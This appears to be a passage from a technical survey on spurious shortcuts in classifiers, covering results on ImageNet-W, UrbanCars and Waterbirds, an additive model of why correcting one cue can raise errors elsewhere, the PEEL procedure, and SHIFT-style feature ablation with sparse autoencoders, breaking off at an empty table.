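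To test for this shortcut, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark, the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times, to every validation image. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it misclassified some other objects as cartons. Its accuracy on actual cartons rose by 40 points, an increase they call the carton gap. Even CLIP, trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images and used without further training, had a carton gap of 12 to 16 points. CLIP's training data also included watermarked cartons.

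Li and colleagues then retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 with various corrections. Ordinary retraining gave a carton gap of 30 points. Texture augmentation repaints training images in different artistic styles. It made the model less dependent on texture, reducing its accuracy loss on restyled test images from 69.4 to 64.0 points, but it raised the carton gap to 36. Replacing backgrounds also raised the gap to 36. They explain that these edits leave the watermark in place and can make it stand out more.

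This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a six-point rise in the carton gap amounts to three photographs. Across all 1,000 classes, texture augmentation increased the accuracy loss caused by the watermark only slightly, from 25.4 to 25.9 points, and background augmentation slightly reduced it. Correcting for the watermark itself cut the loss to 5.8 points and the carton gap to 14. It also increased the measured dependence on backgrounds from 5.19 to 5.34 points, a difference too small to mean much.

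Li and colleagues also found that large pretrained models were often better than ordinary ones on some cues and worse on others. For example, SWAG, which was pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, lost 19.8 points on artistic renditions of objects, compared with 50.4 for an ordinary model of the same design. But it lost 10.4 points when backgrounds changed, compared with 5.4 for the ordinary model. The two models differ in training data and method, so this comparison can't show what happens when someone removes a shortcut from a given model.

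### Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues propose correcting for every known cue at once. Different edits can interfere with one another when a single classifier is trained on all of them, as texture augmentation may do with the watermark. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, therefore trains a separate last layer for each type of edit, and one for unedited images, on top of a shared network. Another small classifier learns to recognise which type of edit an image has had. For a new image, the method combines the outputs of the last layers, giving more weight to those that suit the image.

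On UrbanCars, where the edits swapped backgrounds and objects between the classes, this reduced the background gap to 2.1 points, the object gap to 2.7 and the joint gap to 5.9. Average accuracy was 96.7%, less than a point below ordinary training. On ImageNet, the carton gap fell from 30 to 10 points, and the losses from changes in texture and background also shrank. A single last layer trained on all the edits had a carton gap of 18 points. Averaging the separate layers equally, without the classifier that chooses between them, gave a gap of 36 points, so the choice of layer matters a lot.

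The method doesn't need cue labels for individual images, but someone must know what all the cues are and be able to edit each one. The ImageNet version covers watermarks, texture and backgrounds, and it doesn't protect against a fourth shortcut that nobody has noticed. Li and colleagues accept this restriction because training data alone can't identify the shortcuts, and because methods designed to infer them did worse in their tests.

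### Newer methods on UrbanCars

Some newer methods narrow both gaps without labels for either cue. Alavi compared several of them with the older ones. Ordinary training produced smaller gaps in these runs than in Li and colleagues' experiments, so the figures can be compared only within the table. The last two columns again show the percentage of predictions that changed when Alavi swapped one cue.

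| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst-group accuracy | Changed by background swap | Changed by object swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.3 | 10.1 | 61.4 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 18.0 |
| JTT | 1.2 | 16.4 | 16.5 | 71.2 | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| GroupDRO | 6.8 | 4.3 | 10.7 | 80.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| DFR | 4.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 86.9 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Sebra | 3.8 | 14.8 | 23.2 | 60.3 | not reported | not reported |
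| ShortcutProbe | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 88.5 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| PEEL | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 94.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

*Sebra* (2025) proposes ranking the images in each class by how strongly they show a spurious cue. In Alavi's three runs, it narrowed the background gap and appeared to widen the object gap. But the object gap had a standard deviation of 8 points across the runs, so it is unclear whether Sebra widens it.

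ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues that looks for shortcuts in a network's features, narrowed all three gaps. It uses held-out images with class labels but no cue labels. In UrbanCars, however, the held-out images are balanced, which gives the method extra information. Alavi also tested ShortcutProbe on Spawrious, a dog-breed dataset whose held-out images came from the same distribution as the training images. There, its worst-group accuracy was no better than with ordinary training (both reached 55.1% on one version, and ShortcutProbe reached 32.7% against 34.1% for ordinary training on the other). The balanced images probably account for much of its success on UrbanCars.

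The choice of labelled images may also explain why DFR did so much better here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, where it left a joint gap of 45.2 points even with labels for both cues. Alavi refitted the last layer with labelled validation images, while Li and colleagues used labelled training images, only 0.25% of which have both cues unusual.

PEEL, Alavi's own method, had the smallest gaps, but this version started from a hand-written list of edits that included swapping the background and the object.

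With JTT, swapping the object changed fewer predictions than before (13.7%, compared with 18.0%), even though the object gap widened from 10.1 to 16.4 points. This casts doubt on the usual reading of the wider gap as greater reliance on the object, and it fits lost support better than substitution. However, counting changed predictions can miss a cue, as it did with Alavi's eight shortcuts.

Other methods keep a large pretrained network frozen and edit its features. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested several on CLIP's features for UrbanCars. They report accuracy on the worst group of each kind instead of gaps. The "oracle" version of PRISM used correct descriptions of both cues, while the standard version used a language model to suggest likely cues from the class names.

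| Linear classifier trained on | Overall accuracy | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited features | 81.2 | 68.6 | 65.3 | 38.7 |
| PRISM | 61.5 | 32.3 | 33.1 | 3.2 |
| PRISM, oracle | 67.9 | 49.2 | 45.2 | 17.7 |
| Mertia and colleagues' method | 90.6 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 81.2 |

Even with the right cues, PRISM made the classifier worse on every measure. Damage to the core feature is a more likely explanation than a trade between cues like the one in Li and colleagues' experiments, because a trade should help one group while hurting another, and here every group did worse. Mertia and colleagues attribute the result to such a trade. They found that the directions for background and object in CLIP's features overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, and suggest that removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. But they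 also say that removing several directions can destroy information about the class.

Their own method avoids both problems on this dataset. It selects pairs of images from different classes that CLIP places unusually close together. Of the 986 pairs selected, 94.8% shared a background type, an object type or both, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a linear map that pushes these pairs apart while keeping images of the same class together. This doesn't require identifying which cue made two images similar, so the map can correct for both cues at once. Accuracy rose by 17 points on images where only the background was unusual, 18 where only the object was, and 42 where both were.

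## Why correcting one cue can raise errors elsewhere

On UrbanCars, correcting for the background alone made networks worse on images where only the object was unusual. An additive model by Alavi explains how this can happen even if the networks give the object no more weight than before.

### An additive model of cues

The model contains one core feature and any number of shortcuts. Each is a two-valued signal that points to the right label with a fixed probability. The signals are independent given the label, so among waterbirds, for example, a misleading background doesn't change the chance of a misleading watermark.

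Independence means that the evidence adds up. A signal that is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds of the label it points to by $p/(1-p)$, so on a logarithmic scale it contributes

$$\lambda(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With enough training data, logistic regression gives each feature exactly this weight. Call a shortcut aligned if it points to the right label for a given input, and flipped if it points to the wrong one. When the core feature is right, the model's margin in favour of the right label is

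$$M = \lambda_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{aligned}}\lambda_j - \sum_{\text{flipped}}\lambda_j$$

The model classifies the input correctly if $M$ is positive.

Randomising a shortcut's values in the training inputs neutralises it. The shortcut is then right half the time, so its weight is $\ln 1 = 0$ and it drops out of the formula. The other weights don't change, because each depends only on its own feature's reliability.

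Suppose the core feature is right 88% of the time, shortcut A 95% and shortcut B 92%. Their weights are 1.99, 2.94 and 2.44. The table shows the margin for each kind of input.

| Flipped shortcuts | Nothing neutralised | A neutralised | B neutralised | Both neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.38 | 4.43 | 4.94 | 1.99 |
| A only | 1.49 | 4.43 | −0.95 | 1.99 |
| B only | 2.49 | −0.45 | 4.94 | 1.99 |
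| Both | −3.39 | −0.45 | −0.95 | 1.99 |

When only B is flipped, the original model is right by a margin of 2.49. Neutralising A removes 2.94 from that margin, leaving −0.45, which is an error. When both cues are flipped, neutralising A raises the margin from −3.39 to −0.45, and neutralising B as well raises it to 1.99. Neutralising A leaves B's weight at 2.44, so the new error occurs because the model loses A's support, not because it relies more on B.

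In this example, neutralising only A is worse than no correction by some measures. The original model fails on one of the four kinds of input, but with A neutralised it fails on two, because B now outweighs the core feature and the model follows B. Its accuracy on new data like the training data also falls from 98.1% to 92%. Neutralising B as well fixes all four kinds of input but lowers that accuracy to 88%, because the core feature is wrong 12% of the time.

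### Which groups gain and which lose

The worst case for any model of this kind is an input on which every remaining shortcut is flipped. Neutralising one of them removes a negative term from the margin, so the lowest margin always rises. Alavi concludes that worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage, the share of shortcuts neutralised, increases. But it may not rise immediately, and in the example it stays at zero until both shortcuts are neutralised.

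Neutralising a shortcut can cause errors in groups where it was aligned with the correct label. The model begins to misclassify such a group exactly when the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's weight. This requires another shortcut that is flipped in that group and still in use.

Neutralising only some of the shortcuts is enough if the core feature outweighs the rest combined. If the core feature in the example were right 93% of the time, its weight would be 2.59. That is more than B's weight but less than A's, so neutralising A alone would fix every group, while neutralising B alone would not. The smallest sufficient set always consists of the heaviest shortcuts.

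Alavi proves the same rule for noiseless data, in which the core feature and the remaining shortcuts are always right during training. Gradient descent then moves towards the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and a feature's influence depends on how large it is in the input. If we scale the weights to a fixed total length, neutralising one shortcut increases the weights on the others. In one simulation, the weights on two remaining shortcuts rose from 0.467 to 0.548 and from 0.408 to 0.480. Both rose by about 17%, as did the core feature's weight, so none of the three gained influence relative to the others.

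### When the shortcuts are correlated

The result is different if the shortcuts overlap. Suppose the core feature is the same, but B is an exact copy of A, so both are right on the same 95% of inputs. Together they provide only as much evidence as one of them alone, 2.94. Gradient descent from equal starting weights splits this evenly, giving each a weight of 1.47. Making A random doubles B's weight to 2.94.

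When the copied signal is wrong, the margin is 1.99 − 2.94 = −0.95 both before and after the correction. The correction moved the weight but did not improve the worst margin, whereas in the independent example it raised the worst margin by almost 3.

The omitted-variable formula describes the same kind of transfer in ordinary regression. Khani and Liang study shortcuts that are correlated through the core features, and conclude that removing one makes a model more susceptible to the rest. That is true in their setting, but Alavi's model shows that errors can also rise for other reasons.

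The difference affects when developers need to test for other shortcuts. With lost support, the remaining shortcut already influenced the original model, so a sensitive enough test could have found it before the first correction. Substitution can make the model rely on a cue it barely used before, so developers have to repeat the test after each correction.

### Four shortcuts on cats and dogs

Alavi tested the theory by training small ResNet-18 networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs. The images carried four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a coloured border and a faint pattern of stripes. Each shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. Alavi trained five networks for each of the 16 possible combinations of neutralised shortcuts, then tested each network on all 16 combinations of aligned and flipped shortcuts.

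Ordinary networks were right on 99.2% of images like the training images but had a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%. Neutralising one shortcut raised the average worst-group accuracy to 0.1%, two to 0.7%, three to 6.3% and all four to 70.9%.

The additive rule predicts this pattern. A network that used only the animal was right about 73% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 1. Each shortcut had a weight of 2.94 by the same formula, so any one of them could outweigh the animal. Someone who neutralised three of the four shortcuts and looked only at worst-group accuracy might have concluded that the method hardly worked. Neutralising all four also lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 73.0%.

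The experiment compared a group's accuracy before and after neutralising one more shortcut, for a total of 512 comparisons. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly neutralised shortcut had been aligned and the model was still using another that was flipped.

Substitution would also lower accuracy in those groups, so we can't infer which process caused the changes from their direction. Two other measurements are more informative. Alavi measured how far flipping each shortcut moved the margin on each image, then added up these effects to predict accuracy when several were flipped together. The predictions explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy, so the networks did combine the cues almost additively. The shortcuts that remained in use also moved the margin about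 as much on average as in the ordinary networks (5.27 compared with 5.50).

Contrary to one of the theory's predictions, accuracy fell when another shortcut was neutralised in groups where every flipped shortcut had already been neutralised. The drop averaged 8.5 points, and 24.5 points when the newly neutralised shortcut was the last one left. The theory predicted no change because the core feature and any remaining shortcuts all favour the correct answer in these groups. But some of the photographs are hard to classify by the animal alone, and the model had relied on the aligned shortcuts to get them right. The simple rule doesn't account for this because it covers only inputs on which the core feature is right.

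### Did the remaining cue gain weight?

The experiment on Waterbirds with an added watermark has the same structure as the worked example. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs of a pretrained ResNet-50. The figures for the first correction combine the original accuracies with the changes Alavi measured.

| Misleading cues | No correction | Background corrected | Watermark corrected | Both corrected |
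|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 |
| Background only | 91.9 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 98.6 |
| Watermark only | 97.3 | 93.5 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Both | 66.5 | 93.5 | 85.8 | 98.3 |

After either correction, the corrected cue hardly affected accuracy. For example, with the background corrected, accuracy on images with a misleading watermark was 93.5% whichever background they had. Each correction also lowered accuracy on images where only the other cue was misleading, by 3.8 points for the watermark correction and 5.7 for the background correction.

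The size of these losses can't be worked out from average weights. On average, the bird had more influence than the background and watermark combined, so the additive rule predicts no errors in any group, even before the correction. The errors came from individual images in which the bird was harder to recognise than usual or the cues were stronger. Alavi accepts that only the direction of the changes is a fair test of the theory here.

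Correcting the background raised the watermark's effect on the margin from 2.6 to 3.3, and correcting the watermark raised the background's effect from 4.4 to 5.0. But correcting the watermark also raised the effect of swapping the bird by a larger proportion, from 9.3 to 11.2, so the background became slightly less influential relative to the bird. These networks therefore seem to show mostly lost support, at least when the watermark was corrected.

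The CLIP results suggest that the effect of correcting a cue depends on how much of the network is retrained. When Alavi trained only a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features, correcting the background lowered the watermark's effect from 5.6 to 4.9, but accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading still fell from 96.2% to 89.5%. When Alavi fine-tuned the whole network, the same correction raised the watermark's effect from 2.6 to 4.0, and accuracy on such images fell from 98.4% to 94.8%.

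The linear classifier lost accuracy without any sign of substitution, while the fine-tuned network may have both substituted another cue and lost the support of the corrected one. But the CLIP results don't include the effect of the bird itself, so part of either change could come from a change in the overall scale of the outputs.

One of the cat and dog runs showed substitution more clearly. The ordinary network barely used the stripes, and randomising them moved its margin by only 0.08. After Alavi neutralised the other three shortcuts, randomising the stripes moved the margin by 2.97. The stripes had been as reliable as the other shortcuts from the start, so under the additive model the network should already have been using them.

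*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers a possible explanation. It shows that a strong feature can hold back the learning of a weaker one if the two differ greatly in strength and the network's learning of them is linked. Removing the strong feature could then let the network learn the weaker one. This would be substitution between shortcuts that are independent given the label, which Alavi's model rules out.

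Hermann and colleagues found a preference for easily extracted features, which also suggests that log-odds weights suit linear models better than deep ones. Linear models were relatively unbiased compared with the statistically best classifier. Adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units made a network rely too much on the easier feature, and deeper networks did so more. On bird photographs, a ResNet-18 was also far more sensitive to the background than its reliability justified.

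### Shortcuts that hide behind one another

Alavi next added four more shortcuts to the cat and dog images, making eight, and neutralised only the original four. Training the network to ignore those four did not teach it to ignore irrelevant cues in general. On groups where only the new shortcuts were flipped, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Of the 15 such groups, 11 got significantly worse and none improved. The other four each had a single flipped shortcut, which the three aligned ones could still outweigh.

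The additive model also explains why counting changed predictions often failed to reveal any of the eight shortcuts. If each shortcut has a weight of 2.94, all eight add 23.5 to the margin when they are aligned. Flipping one lowers this to 17.7, a drop far too small to change the answer, even though the network relies heavily on that shortcut. In the actual networks, randomising any one shortcut changed at most 1.3% of predictions.

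The problem can arise with only two shortcuts. Suppose the core feature contributes 1 to the margin and each shortcut contributes 0.8. When all three agree, the margin is 2.6. Flipping either shortcut alone lowers it to 1, so no prediction changes and the test stops. Flipping both lowers it to −0.6, which is an error. If the training data never contain an input with a flipped shortcut, as in the noiseless version of the theory, testing one edit at a time on similar data will never reveal the problem.

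*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports a similar failure in a different measure, one meant to reflect how readily a network learns a given label. On Waterbirds, the measure gave too low a rank to a shortcut that was right 95% of the time. Most of the birds are landbirds, so always answering "landbird" acted as another shortcut and masked the first. The paper concludes that when there are several shortcuts, the measure cannot detect one that the network learns later than another.

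### Why retraining the last layer sometimes works

The additive model assumes that the core feature is available to be weighted. This was true of the ImageNet-pretrained network used for the two-cue bird photographs. With both cues neutralised, retraining only its last layer gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network.

The cat and dog network reached only 19.0% with the same method. It started from random weights, and the four shortcuts were enough to fit almost all its training data. When Alavi swapped the animal and left the shortcuts unchanged, the ordinary network's predictions never changed to match the new animal, so its last layer had little information about the animal to reweight.

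Methods that reweight groups had a different problem, a shortage of images in which all four shortcuts mislead. Each shortcut misleads in 5% of training images, so all four mislead in about 6 images per million, and the expected number in the training set of 8,000 was 0.05. GroupDRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.4% and JTT reached 0.2%. Editing the images avoids this shortage because it can create combinations that the original data lack.

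Pretraining on more data helped with the bird photographs but didn't remove the shortcuts. Across six pretrained networks, worst-group accuracy after ordinary training ranged from 54.7% for a ResNet-18 to 85.4% for the largest CLIP model.

### What faulty edits do

An edit meant to change only a shortcut may also damage the core feature. For example, an image editor asked to replace the sea behind a gull might turn the gull into a landbird. If an automatic checker accepts the image and keeps the label "waterbird", training on it discourages the network from using the bird to classify the image.

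In the version of the theory with noisy data, these mistakes lower the core feature's apparent reliability and so its weight. Let $p$ be the core feature's true reliability and $R$ the total weight of the remaining shortcuts. The model classifies every group correctly as long as the share of faulty edits is below

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

where $\sigma$ converts a log-odds weight back into a probability. In the example with a 93% reliable core feature, neutralising A leaves B, for which $\sigma(R)$ is 0.92. The tolerance is 0.01/0.86, or about 1.2%. With B neutralised too, $\sigma(R)$ is 0.5 and the tolerance rises to 50%. Partial coverage may therefore be enough when the edits are perfect but leave almost no room for error.

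A faulty edit can do much more harm when the data are noiseless. Suppose someone has neutralised the background but not the watermark, which matches the label in every training image. A single faulty edit then produces an image of a landbird with a waterbird's watermark and the label "waterbird". On the features that the model still uses, this image is identical to one of a genuine landbird with a misleading watermark, so a model that fits the faulty image must misclassify the genuine one.

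The classifier with the widest possible gap between the classes then gives no weight to the core feature, the bird. The watermark separates every training image correctly, including the faulty one, while the bird indicates the wrong class on that image. To prove this, we pair the faulty image with a genuine one that has the opposite background. When we average their margins, the contributions of the bird and the background cancel, so putting weight on either can't increase the smaller margin.

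In a simulation with 1,000 training examples, one faulty edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent. The core feature still had considerable weight then, but the model had begun to fit the faulty example. This result requires the remaining shortcuts to be perfectly reliable. A single genuine example with a misleading watermark would give the core feature some weight again. Penalising large weights also helped, and with a moderate penalty the model tolerated up to five faulty edits.

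Real networks were also more fragile under partial coverage. When 5% of the edits to the bird photographs pasted in a bird of the wrong class, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4% with only the background corrected, but from 98.2% to 96.8% with both cues corrected. Alavi's predicted tolerances of 10% and 50% were far too high. They assumed classes of equal size, but only 21% of the birds were waterbirds. Adjusting for the imbalance gave 3% and 21%, which fit the results, but Alavi made this adjustment after seeing the first predictions fail.

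With all four shortcuts neutralised, worst-group accuracy on cats and dogs fell gradually as the share of faulty edits rose, from 73.3% with none to 54.7% at 30%.

The theory also assumes that the edits reach every training image. In another version of the cat and dog experiment, Alavi edited each image only half the time. The shortcuts kept some of their weight. With all four shortcuts covered, worst-group accuracy was 40.3% instead of 70.9%.

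### PEEL

Alavi turned these results into a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). It starts with an ordinary network and a list of possible edits, such as replacing the background. PEEL applies each edit to held-out images and measures how far it moves the margin, compared with harmless changes such as mirroring the image. It then audits 50 examples of each edit that has a significant effect and discards any kind of edit that too often changes the object itself. Finally, it retrains the network on images with the remaining edits applied, and repeats the process until no new edit has a significant effect.

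In the additive model, ranking edits by their effect on the margin finds the shortcuts in order of weight. Repeating the test also lets PEEL detect shortcuts that gain weight along the way, as it did with the stripes. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6% on the two-cue birds and from 71.3% to 60.8% on cats and dogs.

The best results relied on exact edits, which were possible only because the researchers had built the images from separate parts. A second version, MD-PEEL, uses the network's mistakes to identify possible edits. A vision-language model describes images that are hard for the network to classify and images that it classifies confidently, and a language model suggests how the contexts of the two sets differ. The next table compares MD-PEEL's worst-group accuracy when it chose from a library of exact edits and when it used an image generator.

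| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5 | 98.0 | 78.9 |
| Waterbirds | 74.1 | 93.5 | 80.0 |
| UrbanCars | 20.0 | 94.1 | 72.0 |
| CelebA | 44.8 | not available | 42.8 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1 | not available | 73.2 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1 | not available | 46.5 |

Generated edits improved on ordinary training in five of the six cases but were much less effective than exact edits. The generator rarely damaged the object, but it often failed to change the shortcut. On the bird and car images, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. MD-PEEL with generated edits never corrected the watermark shortcut. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, the audit rejected every edit in two of the three runs, so the procedure returned the original network.

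Finding shortcuts from a model's mistakes also requires a careful choice of baseline. MD-PEEL tests its edits on the images with the most extreme margins, which almost any large edit will make less extreme. When Alavi made 30 changes that should not have mattered, such as replacing a background with another of the same type, the original test flagged 10 of them. Alavi then used such changes as the baseline, which removed these false alarms without altering which edits the procedure finally chose.

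MD-PEEL was less successful with text. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and a known shortcut is to answer yes when the sentences share many words. MD-PEEL found differences in style but did not identify word overlap as a shortcut. After it retrained the classifier, accuracy on a test designed to expose the word-overlap shortcut rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. Training on 12 general kinds of rewriting, without trying to discover the shortcut, reached 64.7%.

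PEEL also calculates an upper limit on the error rate for new images changed by one of its edits. For the bird images with two cues, the limit was about 8% to 9%, and the measured error was below 2%. The limit applies to one edit at a time, so it doesn't cover changing the background and watermark together. It also doesn't cover shortcuts that none of the edits change.

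## Switching off features that interpretability identifies

PEEL tests a list of edits. Researchers can instead look inside the network for the features behind its decisions and switch off those that are irrelevant to the task. In principle, this could expose shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations in more readable terms. If $x$ is the list of activations at some point in the model, the SAE expresses it as

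$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on input $x$. The term $b$ is constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalises both the error and the total activity of the features, so only a few features are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as words about nursing.

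In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for Pythia-70M, a language model with only about 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 64 features for every number in $x$, and the SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Human raters gave the features that mattered most in the experiment below an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most important neurons. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so they may have been better at interpreting them than most people.

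### The SHIFT procedure

Marks and colleagues used these features in a procedure called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). It starts with a classifier built on a language model, along with the classifier's training data.

The first step is to find the features that affect the classifier's accuracy. The effect of feature $i$ on an input is

$$\text{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x)$$

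where $m$ is the classifier's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right label. Measuring this exactly would mean running the model again for every feature. Marks and colleagues instead estimated it from the gradient of the loss at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value, and kept the features with the largest effects.

Next, a person decides whether each feature is relevant to the task by looking at the passages of ordinary text on which it is most active and the words whose probabilities change most when it is switched off. In the experiment, the researchers marked one feature for removal because it responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse".

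They then set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs. Finally, they can retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still off.

Unlike GroupDRO, SHIFT doesn't need examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree. It also doesn't need labels for the concept being removed, which LEACE requires. The person who judges the features supplies the side information that Lin and colleagues proved necessary.

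### The test on biographies

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The classifier was a logistic regression on Pythia-70M's activations, averaged over each biography. They found 67 features behind its decisions and judged 55 of them irrelevant, many of which detected gendered pronouns or names.

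The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50%.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
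| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The concept bottleneck, an alternative method, lets the classifier use only each biography's similarity to 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". For the two rows with gender labels, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to pick the neurons or features that contributed most to gender accuracy. Features chosen by human judgement, without the balanced data, matched the profession accuracy of features picked this way, and accuracy on the worst group was 13 points higher. Switching off neurons worked much less well than switching off features.

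Since the four groups are the same size, the first two columns also show the classifier's accuracy on biographies that fit the training pattern and on those that broke it. SHIFT lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 92.5% on male professors and female nurses, and raised it from 24.5% to 84.5% on female professors and male nurses. After retraining, the figures were 95.1% and 91.1%.

### Why gender did not return after retraining

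More surprisingly, retraining further shrank the gap between biographies that fit the pattern and those that broke it, from 8 points to 4. Gender still predicted every label in the data, so nothing in the training discouraged the classifier from using it again. By contrast, refitting the profession classifier after LEACE had undone much of the reduction in the gender gap.

This was a fairly gentle test. According to an appendix to the paper, Marks and colleagues retrained only the logistic regression, for a single pass through the data, and kept the language model frozen. The classifier could give more weight to any gender information that had survived, but the language model couldn't learn a new way to detect gender. This may matter, since Alavi's CLIP experiments showed possible signs of substitution only after the whole network was trained. Later layers can also partly compensate for an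 ablation without any training, as the next section describes, but here that wasn't enough to restore the reliance on gender.

The result also doesn't show that the gender information was gone. Training tends to favour easily extracted cues, so switching off 55 features may only have made gender harder to extract than profession. Marks and colleagues measured the classifier's answers but didn't test whether a new probe could still recover gender from the edited activations.

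Some of that information could be in the error term, $\epsilon(x)$. SHIFT leaves the errors in place because a person can't interpret them, but they affect the model's behaviour. In a separate experiment on verb agreement, removing the errors from the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted its performance. A shortcut that the SAEs captured badly could therefore remain intact after SHIFT.

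The data also contained only one shortcut, and the researchers knew what it was. They judged features by their relevance to the task, which doesn't require that knowledge, but we can't tell from this experiment how well people would judge features tied to an unfamiliar shortcut.

An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the dataset is too simple to validate such methods. With pronouns and gendered titles deleted from the biographies, a linear classifier trained on an early layer of the same kind of model reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining. When SHIFT left the word embeddings alone and switched off only features from later in the model, accuracy was 84% overall and 58.5% on the worst group. Much of SHIFT's success, then, came from something close to deleting words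 from the input.

That worked here even though other proxies for gender must have remained, as they did in the CVs that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys studied. Professors and nurses write about very different work, so the words for their jobs were probably much easier for the model to use than the weaker proxies for gender. Two similar professions would be a harder test.

### Replacing the human judge

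Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic benchmark for SAEs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, takes the place of the human judge. The benchmark's score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

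The formula's three terms are accuracy before ablation, accuracy after ablation, and the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. The original SHIFT experiment without retraining would score about 0.86 by this formula.

The language model judge's ratings agreed only moderately with human ratings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. However, SAEs that did well with the judge also tended to do well without it, with a correlation of 0.81.

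Better SAEs made the procedure simpler. Marks and colleagues used 16 SAEs at different points in Pythia-70M. Karvonen and colleagues built a version of that set-up, which raised profession accuracy from 59% to 88%. A single SAE of a newer type, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, reached 90%. The older SAE for the word embeddings reached 86% alone, which supports the criticism that the task is mostly about individual words.

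The most revealing results came from Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model from Google. Its classifiers relied more on profession than on gender, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the task and removed profession instead. The table shows the best results from any SAE.

| Model and professions | Cue removed | Profession accuracy, before and after | Gender accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
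| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | Gender | 72% → 91% | 77% → 52% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | Gender | 63% → 88% | 86% → 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor or nurse | Profession | 86% → 65% | 64% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect or journalist | Profession | 80% → 55% | 69% → 94% |

On biographies of female professors and male nurses, the first Gemma classifier originally followed profession about 72% of the time. After the ablation, it followed gender about 68% of the time. Nobody retrained the classifier, so gender seems to have decided more cases because profession no longer outweighed it, rather than because the classifier learned a new proxy. The Gemma results also show that the same procedure can remove the core feature and leave the shortcut if the judge selects that feature.

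### Larger language models

In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the professor and nurse test on two Gemma models and compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso. CircuitLasso fits a linear classifier to the features of a single SAE, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. A person then looks through the features with the largest weights and switches off those related to gender. The classifier uses the remaining features directly, without converting them back into activations.

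Each cell gives profession accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
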